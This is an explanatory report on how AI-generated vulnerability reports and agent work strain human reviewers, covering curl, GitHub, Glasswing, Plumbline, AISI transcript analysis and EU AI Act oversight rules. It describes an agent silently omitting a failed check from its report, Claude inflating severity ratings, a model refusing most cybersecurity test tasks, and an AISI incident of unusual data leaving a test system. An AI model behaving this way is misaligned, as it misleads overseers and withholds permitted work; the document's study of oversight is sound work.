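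The 11% confirmed here is not directly comparable with the earlier 15–16%, because the curl project had since adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Even so, the share of ordinary bugs was 80%, far above the roughly 43% seen earlier in the year.

Requiring a demonstration therefore works well against worthless reports but much less well when many reports are real. Suppose that a review still takes 60 minutes and a check five, and that fixing and announcing a vulnerability takes six hours. One batch contains 100 reports, of which 5% are vulnerabilities and the rest are false. Another contains 200, of which 15% are vulnerabilities and 43% are ordinary bugs, which also pass the check.

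| Hours of work | 100 mostly false reports | 200 mostly real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing, without the check | 100 | 200 |
| Reviewing, with the check | 13 | 133 |
| Fixing the vulnerabilities | 30 | 180 |
| Total without the check | 130 | 380 |
| Total with the check | 43 | 313 |

The check reduces reviewers' work by two thirds on the first batch and by less than a fifth on the second, even before anyone fixes the 86 ordinary bugs.

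Stenberg lists the tasks each report involves: verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a fix, finding out when the bug first appeared, writing an advisory for users, and discussing all this with the reporter and the team. A reproducer mainly shortens verification. It also helps with the fix, because the maintainers can turn it into a permanent test, and they can run it on old versions to see which ones have the bug.

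A good demonstration can still leave much work to do, as the most serious curl flaw of the year shows. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report came with a packaged environment that reproduced the attack, and Stenberg praised both. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, but users didn't get the fix until 14 October, 29 days after the report, even though the team shortened its release schedule by two weeks.

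Reports that uncover no serious vulnerability can also take months to settle. One concerned web addresses whose host name starts with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. Curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but decided that the risk was too small for a CVE, a public identification number for a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. Stenberg says MITRE asked for curl's reasons in February, May and June, and got much the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June.

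### What counts as a complete report

Other organisations have responded by asking more of the people who send reports. GitHub, which pays for reports of vulnerabilities in its own service, now applies three requirements more strictly: a submission must include a working demonstration of real harm, it must fall within the published scope, and the sender must have validated the output of any tool, including AI. GitHub treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" something without demonstrating it. It also wants reports to be short, with a summary, steps to reproduce the flaw and a statement of what an attacker could achieve.

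The Cloud Native Computing Foundation supports Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, some of them run by people in their spare time. It advises people who find flaws to test a full demonstration, draft a repair, review everything themselves and stay available for questions. It advises maintainers to publish a threat model, which lists the attacks the software is meant to withstand. Stenberg has written a similar guide for people who report flaws in open-source projects.

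| | GitHub | CNCF | Stenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Required, and it must show real harm | Expected; reports without one get low priority | Expected, ideally a stand-alone program |
| Proposed repair | Not on the list | Yes, tested | Yes, even if imperfect |
| Human's part | Validate the findings before submission | Review everything and answer questions | Write the first paragraph and stay available |
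| Limits on what counts | List of ineligible findings | The project's threat model | The project's documentation |

GitHub can be stricter about demonstrations because it has paid staff, controls rewards and can affect a reporter's reputation score. CNCF's rule is more lenient towards someone who has found a real flaw but can't write an exploit. In the model, the rule keeps *s* higher by delaying doubtful reports instead of discarding them.

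The last row of the table matters most when the reports are accurate. For example, if a program already requires full administrator rights, using those rights to delete a file is not a vulnerability, even if the report correctly demonstrates the deletion. A finder can check a report against the threat model before sending it. CNCF estimates that a maintainer may need hours or days to evaluate one such report, so ruling out a whole class of reports in advance can save more time than another demonstration.

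A few months after introducing rules about the content of reports, GitHub (2026) still described a growing queue and changed the rewards as well. From 27 July, its public programme pays 250 dollars for a low-severity flaw and 10,000 for a critical one. Invited researchers get 1,000 dollars for a low-severity flaw and at least 30,000 for a critical one. Researchers qualify for this group with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. Reporters without a track record can send up to four reports while they establish one.

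The higher rewards give people a reason to send a few good reports instead of many doubtful ones. The limit on newcomers is easier to evade, because someone with five accounts could send 20 reports. Reporters banned by curl came back under new names in a similar way.

### From checking to fixing

CNCF divides the work on vulnerabilities into scanning, assessing the results, developing and releasing fixes, and installing them. AI has sped up scanning the most, so findings pile up waiting to be assessed. Once maintainers have assessed them, the findings pile up again waiting for fixes. Kubernetes, which has a more elaborate process than most projects, was starting to get stuck at that stage too.

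The largest public record of such a queue comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports some of the findings to open-source projects and publishes a ledger of them. The security firm VulnCheck has followed the ledger from the start. The first column below comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The second comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), except for the number of reported flaws, which comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

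| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and identified human validation as the bottleneck. If each review took an hour, the remaining 23,000 would take one full-time reviewer about 13 years.

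Most of the findings that reached maintainers are still unrepaired, but the count of 217 repairs is probably too low. Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The latest figures, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), are 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched. VulnCheck's reported and fixed findings add up to almost the same total, 5,083. The two sources therefore differ mainly in the share of flaws repaired, which was 4% in the ledger at the start of November and 12% in Anthropic's figures at the end of the month.

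Both shares may make the maintainers look slower than they are, because more than half of the unfixed reports in the November ledger had been added since early September and a careful repair can take weeks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. He also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Even so, Anthropic's count of patched findings rose by only 208 between early September and the end of November, or about 17 a week. At that rate, the 4,458 unpatched flaws would take about five years to patch.

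Maintainers also need to know which flaws to fix first, and Claude's severity ratings were a poor guide because it rated so many flaws as urgent. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings are true positives, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a true positive: of curl's 45 reports, 91% described a real defect, but 11% described a vulnerability. A maintainer who plans around the higher figure will expect to handle mostly vulnerabilities, when most of the reports describe other bugs.

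### Reviewing code that agents write

Agents also produce code faster than people can read it. In autumn 2026 someone used a group of agents to rewrite curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a claimed cost of $8,600. If one person read 300 lines an hour, reading the Rust code once would take over 1,100 hours, or more than six months of full-time work.

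The agents could work that fast partly because curl already has thousands of test cases, as Stenberg points out. People built up these runnable checks over decades, and an agent can use them to compare its version with the original without asking anyone. The tests reveal little about behaviour that nobody thought to test. During the same three weeks, the curl team made over 200 bug fixes. The rewrite lacks these fixes, and whoever maintains it would have to review them as well.

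In the original project, people approve every change, and AI tools also review it. Stenberg considers the human reviews much better, but the tools often find another problem or two in a complicated change after people can find nothing more. This is one experienced maintainer's impression, not a measurement. It suggests that AI review improves the code but does not replace human review. The reviewers' workload may therefore not fall at all, especially since somebody has to address each valid comment from the tools.

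Research reviewers face a similar queue, such as the 45 potential papers from the agent swarms. A rerun can confirm the numbers in a draft, but someone still has to decide which correct results matter, as with curl's 41 real defects.

### Who should bear the cost?

One reason to make senders do more of the work is that they can profit from sending reports that are unlikely to succeed. Sending a report pays off on average when *p* × *R* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance of a reward, *R* is the reward and *k* is the cost of preparing the report. At GitHub's lowest public rate of 250 dollars, a report with a 5% chance of success is worth an average of 12.50 dollars to its sender. If an AI model can write one for a dollar, it makes sense to send it, even though checking it will probably take the reviewer an hour.

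Requiring a demonstration raises *k*, mainly for false reports. A good reproducer for a real flaw is now "just a prompt or two", according to Stenberg, while someone reporting an imaginary flaw has to put effort into faking one. If the sender leaves the reproducer out, the maintainers have to build it themselves, because they need a test for the repair. There are also far more potential senders than maintainers.

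But making senders do all the validation can leave users exposed for longer. Flaws waiting in Anthropic's review queue remain unreported, and attackers with similar tools may find them. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the findings in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them. Projects also can't turn away badly prepared reports, because if curl ignores a real vulnerability, its users remain at risk regardless of who should have checked the report.

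OSS Scanner, by contrast, shifts validation to maintainers, and VulnCheck criticises it for this. Projects have to sign up for the service, and curl did so because its maintainers want to know about bugs. Requiring consent makes the arrangement fairer, but it doesn't reduce the maintainers' work. After the 45 reports, Stenberg wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this minor.

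The companies that build curl and similar software into their products are a third group, which benefits from the work but mostly doesn't pay for it. CNCF asks them to fund computing and professional help with assessing reports, and to give expert employees time for the work. Stenberg asks them to buy support contracts. curl kept serving paying customers during the July pause, which might have given worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

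The fairest way to divide the work is for each side to do what it can do most easily. The sender can supply a working demonstration of the problem, a short summary, the affected versions and a draft fix, since most of this takes little effort with AI. The maintainers know the software and its users, so they should judge severity and approve the fix. A sender with thousands of findings should also release them at a pace the project can handle, or pay for extra help. When the 45 reports arrived, Stenberg had to pace them himself, entering them in curl's public tracker over several days to spare his team.

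Inside the shop, the same company pays for the agent and the engineer, so it can compare their costs. Before a report reaches the engineer, a program can rerun the agent's query on the snapshot for almost nothing and send the report back to the agent if the numbers don't match. If the agent also looks for faults that haven't caused an outage yet, the shop should limit how many it reports each week to the number the engineer has time to fix, starting with the most harmful.

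## Where human oversight fits

When the shop limits how many faults its agent may report each week, it is overseeing the agent rather than checking a finding. A check tests one claim, often within minutes, while oversight also has to cover what the agent never reported, who may act on a result, and who is responsible if it is wrong.

### Findings the agent never reported

Suppose the shop's agent inspects all 12 of the shop's services every night. One morning it reports five problems, each with a query. The engineer runs the queries on the snapshot and gets the expected numbers every time. All five findings are correct, but the report omits the most expensive fault of the week. The refund service has been paying some customers twice since Tuesday. The agent's query on the refund logs timed out, and the agent moved on without mentioning refunds in its report.

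The engineer needs a list, written before the run, of everything the agent has to cover, because rerunning the five queries more carefully wouldn't show what they left out. If the report must mark each of the 12 services as "problem found", "no problem found" or "not inspected", a program can detect that refunds are missing from it.

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes such a list for research agents. If a study plans 24 runs and 20 succeed, its records must account for all 24, and repeating a failed run doesn't change the total. Someone who sees only the 20 results may find them consistent.

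Even a skilled reviewer needs a list of the required files to tell whether a study's files are complete. Suppose a reviewer receives identical files from two studies, with the same results file absent from both. One study's approved plan required that file, and the other's made it optional. Only the first study is incomplete, but a reviewer who sees only the files has to judge both the same way.

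Waks and Glocker also ran a small test with eight pairs of study packages. Each pair had a sound version and one with a planted fault. They showed the packages one at a time to 18 AI judges. When the fault left a contradiction in the package, such as unequal budgets for the methods being compared, 16 to 18 judges flagged it. Only two flagged a missing description of how the data had been divided, and only one flagged a missing results file.

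No judge said a faulty package was sound. In most of the cases they didn't flag, the judges abstained, as they had been told to do when they lacked information. Someone could therefore mistake "nothing flagged" for approval. Eight home-made pairs are too few to estimate how often AI judges miss omissions in general.

Code reviewers have the same difficulty, because a code change shows what an agent added but not what it left out. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), the small model Llama-8B accepted all nine changes that had real omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of them. Qwen-32B caught only 17% even when it read the agent's whole transcript. In an artificial set of 15 omissions, GPT-4.1 caught 53% and Llama-8B 7%, but both caught all 15 when the researchers named the missing item. On real runs, similar hints also led reviewers to reject more work that was sound. Newer models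 may do better, but they also need to know what the agent was asked to do.

### Who may act on a finding

The engineer's query can confirm that payments fail more often on version 12. It doesn't settle whether the agent may roll the shop back, which has risks of its own, such as losing orders that only version 12 can read. Zhao and colleagues define five levels of authority by the most an agent does without a new human decision. The shop examples are invented:

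| Level | What the system may do | Example from the shop | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: analytic | Score or rank data it receives | Rank servers by error rate | Interprets the result and acts |
| L1: copilot | Summarise, explain and recommend | Suggest a cause from logs the engineer supplies | Chooses the evidence and carries out every action |
| L2: read-only investigator | Choose its own queries | Search the logs and blame version 12 | Approves conclusions and makes all changes |
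| L3: supervised operator | Carry out a limited action that someone has approved | Return to version 11 once the engineer agrees | Authorises each change |
| L4: bounded closed loop | Carry out reversible actions from a pre-approved list | Return to version 11 whenever failures pass a set limit | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions |

Even with a better model, a system needs stronger safeguards to move up each level of this table. For example, L2 needs an audit record and a rule for when to stop, L3 needs a preview of the action and a way to undo it, and L4 needs an emergency off switch.

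None of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited worked at L3. Only two, Nissist and STRATUS, could change a running service, and both worked at L4. Nissist carries out the actions its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can undo its own actions, but its results come from test environments. Neither has evidence from a controlled comparison on a live service.

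There is less evidence on agents that have more authority to act, partly because testing them live exposes real customers to their mistakes. An older system called Narya does have fifteen months of measured results from production, which it could collect safely because it is only allowed to predict machine failures and take a few preventive actions.

Most companies therefore leave the decision to the engineer. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed a support agent at Amazon Web Services through 232 production incidents over 17 weeks. The agent posted a first assessment, typically within 36 seconds, and one of eight on-call engineers decided what to do. D'Antonio and Xie expect people to be held accountable for the results whatever the agent does, which is a good reason to let those people decide.

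In the second half of the study, another agent compared each first assessment with what had resolved the incident, then suggested improvements to the team's troubleshooting instructions. A company could use the same comparison to record where its agent tends to go wrong. The study doesn't show that incidents ended sooner. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm fell below one day in some weeks but was eight days or more in two of the last three weeks, and the study had no comparison group.

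### How Plumbline divides the work

Amazon uses a more elaborate arrangement to check the training of large language models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its loss, or prediction error. Some faults stop the training, but silent faults let the loss keep falling while the program trains the wrong model or trains the right one badly.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe the system that looks for such faults. Its work goes through these steps:

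1. A human reviewer sets the task and approves the agent's plan.
2. The agent runs the checks and searches for the cause of each failure.
3. The reviewer decides each critical change, such as a rerun outside the plan or a repair that alters what a check tests.
4. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records.
5. The reviewer confirms the finding before it reaches the team that will train the model.

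The agent chooses what to run, but each version of Plumbline has fixed rules for what counts as a pass. Every check compares the training with a reference from outside the code under test, such as the model's official files. If a check can't complete its comparison, Plumbline records the result as inconclusive or not evaluated, never as a pass. The reviewer steps in at much the same points where Eigner and colleagues propose four human decisions.

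The raw records matter because a training run can pass its checks despite a serious fault, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model. The loading program swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices in all 32 of the model's experts (specialised sub-networks). Because the matrices were square, their dimensions still looked right. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its convergence checks, which test whether training is stable, not whether the loss has a sensible value.

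The agent spotted the swap while reading the loading code. Comparing a single training step with an independent version of the model then confirmed it. Someone who read only "loss falling, training stable" would have had no reason to object.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 confirmed problems across five models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that had passed their convergence checks. The count doesn't show how many suspected problems the second agent or the reviewer rejected, or how many faults the system missed. The second agent can catch a miscopied number, but it may share the first agent's misunderstandings, as correlated AI judges do.

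Wen and colleagues are moving towards full automation. Each new version includes the checks that the reviewer has accepted, so people have fewer decisions to make. The next step is for the agent to propose and test new checks itself. Approving those checks is probably the last decision Amazon should hand over, because a bad check can let the same fault through in every later training run, whereas a bad diagnosis affects one run.

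### How many findings to check

An engineer who can't check every finding can check a random sample. If a share *e* of the findings is wrong, a single check misses the errors with probability 1 − *e*. The chance that *n* checks catch at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With 4% of findings wrong, 30 checks catch at least one error 71% of the time, and the engineer needs 74 checks to reach 95%. Rarer errors take far more work:

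| Findings that are wrong | Chance that 30 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 4% | 71% | 74 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the batch of findings is large and that checking a finding always exposes any error in it. If checks expose only half of the errors, *e* effectively falls from 4% to 2%. Thirty checks then have a 45% chance of catching at least one error, and a 95% chance requires 149 checks.

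A random sample that catches one error can also miss most of the others. Among 1,000 findings with 40 errors, 74 random checks will find about three and miss about 37. The sample is useful for estimating how often the agent is wrong, so that the engineer can decide whether to trust the batch, repair the agent or check everything. It doesn't cover problems the agent failed to report. To find those, she has to inspect some of the services marked "no problem found" herself.

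When some findings would do far more harm than others if they were wrong, and the engineer can tell in advance which ones, she should check a larger share of those. Suppose the agent produces 200 findings a month and she has time to check 30. For 180 of the findings, acting on a wrong one wastes an hour. For the other 20, which involve changes to the order database, it wastes 50 hours. In both groups, 4% of the findings are wrong.

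| How she spends 30 checks | Hours of damage prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| At random among all 200 | 7.1 |
| All 20 costly findings and 10 of the others | 40.4 |

The weighted sample prevents almost six times as much damage. She still needs the ten random checks of ordinary findings, because she might have misjudged which ones are harmless. She should sort the findings by what somebody would change as a result rather than by the agent's severity rating, since in Anthropic's vulnerability project Claude rated far more flaws as urgent than the maintainers did.

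To estimate the agent's overall error rate, she has to weight each group by its size. If she finds two errors among the 20 costly findings and none among the ten she checks from the other 180, the simple average is 2 in 30, or 6.7%, but the weighted estimate is 1%. That estimate is uncertain because ten checks provide very little evidence about 180 findings.

### How the AI Security Institute reads transcripts

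The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has to oversee more agent activity than anyone can read. It usually reports the share of test tasks that an agent solves. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that this pass rate isn't enough, because it doesn't show why an agent failed, and a bug in the test can make a capable agent look weak.

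For one study, AISI collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. The researchers first read some failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noted anything odd. They then used programs to measure features of the whole collection, such as the length of each transcript and how often the agent called each tool. Finally, they searched for telling phrases and had a language model label the messages in a smaller set.

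The counts showed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. When the researchers examined these transcripts, they found that 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model had entered most of these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so the test marked them wrong. AISI couldn't say whether the model was able to solve those tasks, because the model had never tried.

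AISI lists several weaknesses in its method. The researchers had no sampling procedure for the transcripts they read, so they can't set an upper limit on how common a problem is from reading alone. If a problem appeared in 1% of the transcripts, or about 64, a random sample of 30 would miss it 74% of the time. The language model also labelled only part of the collection and saw messages one at a time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the method is now more interesting than the rates. AISI has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

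AISI used a stricter procedure in July 2026, after its security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the team first stopped the tests and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation through automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts. AISI is also auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed, and it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

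Reviewing every run made sense because a single run could matter. A random sample of ten would have missed any particular run 92% of the time. Scans can cover every transcript, and experts can interpret the results. But the first warning came from network monitoring, not from the agents' own accounts, so an overseer also needs information that the agent doesn't write.

### When reviewers see only the output

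A person can notice that an output is wrong without knowing how to fix it. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) had an agent write programs for Blender, a 3D graphics tool, to draw a house with trees and cars around it. A human evaluator saw only the finished picture and told the agent what was wrong. The researchers did ten runs at each of three levels of detail in the instructions, and none of the 30 produced a fully correct scene.

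The evaluator's comments were accurate, but they led the agent to repeat earlier mistakes. In one sequence, the program counted the ground as an obstacle, so it detected a collision for every tree and car. It ran out of time before placing any of them, and the evaluator saw only that they were missing. In response, the agent rewrote the program and left the house out of the collision test, so objects overlapped. When the evaluator pointed out the overlap, the agent put every object back into the test, including the ground, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

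The cycle ended when researchers told the agent to leave the ground out of the collision test in its code. With this instruction, the agent reached a correct scene within three rounds in each of three new trials. The study was small, with one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models, and the researchers already knew the cause when they gave the hint. Still, many different faults can produce the same picture, just as a broken release and a bank outage can both make a payment fail.

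Showing people the steps an agent took can help them judge its work. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to judge office tasks an agent had finished, such as sorting news articles. They gave the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions (65%) when they had a diagram of the agent's steps, and in 7 of 23 (30%) when they had only the chat window. The diagram helped most when the error was in the structure of the task, for example when two groups of articles went to the wrong places. It helped less when the agent had mistaken a fictional town for a European one, because that step looked normal in the diagram.

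All the tasks in this study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram would also make people reject good work. In another redesign, tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

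### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legally required for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't require a full transcript of an agent's reasoning, and a log that complies may not be enough to reproduce a finding.

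Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output
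- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

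These rules apply to AI systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They also apply to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An agent that investigates failed payments in an online shop would normally belong to neither group, but a similar agent could count as high-risk if it served as a safety component in an electricity network.

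The duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three articles.

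### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight requirements argue that the human ends up approving whatever the system produces. Ding and colleagues point out that a record of acceptances and rejections doesn't show whether an approval was careful or automatic. An engineer who approves findings at random can still have an approval rate that matches the agent's accuracy.

Studies of people at work partly support the critics. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tested AI systems for problems with the help of other AI agents, and they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sometimes only glanced at an agent's work or did not watch it at all. Some noticed trouble only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

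Carelessness is only one reason people miss an agent's errors. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made silent errors. When they missed these errors, they were often still highly confident, because they had run general checks that couldn't expose the problem or had seen evidence of it and misread it. The requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act that people remain aware of automation bias wouldn't have given them a better way to test the agent's work.

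One reply is to test the reviewer as well as the agent. The shop could mix 20 findings it knows are wrong into several months of real ones, and remove them before anyone acts on them. The engineer's approval is much stronger evidence that a finding is right if she rejects 16 of the 20 than if she rejects two. With so few planted findings, a score of 16 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but that is still much more informative than her approval rate. The shop should not do this during an outage, when a false lead could be expensive.

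Another reply is to change what the reviewer decides. Ding and colleagues cite a large study in which an AI system narrowed people's options to a carefully chosen few and let them pick. The people and the system together did better than either alone. They also cite researchers who recommend deliberate friction, small obstacles that make people stop and think before they agree. Before showing the engineer the agent's conclusion, the shop could ask her to write down which result would change her mind.

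Oversight also depends on workload. An engineer who has to approve 200 findings a day and spends two minutes on each needs six hours and 40 minutes. A company that gives her this job on top of her other work has in effect decided that she will approve most of the findings unread. The managers who set the workload should answer for the errors, since she can't reasonably do so.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for audits of AI agents. A named person must sign the final opinion and have the authority to withhold it. The records also list what the auditors left out and why, so the signer knows what wasn't covered. A signature doesn't prove that the signer checked the work closely, but people have a reason to check when their name is on the result and they can refuse to sign.

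The criticism applies most strongly to requiring approval for every routine finding, and much less to requiring it for a few decisions that a reviewer has the time, evidence and power to refuse, as in Plumbline. Where the engineer's approval adds nothing, it may be safer not to require it. For a quick, reversible action such as a return to version 11, the shop could let the agent act within fixed limits, undo the change automatically if payments don't recover, and have the engineer review a sample of these actions each week. She would then have time to read the evidence before anyone changes the order database.
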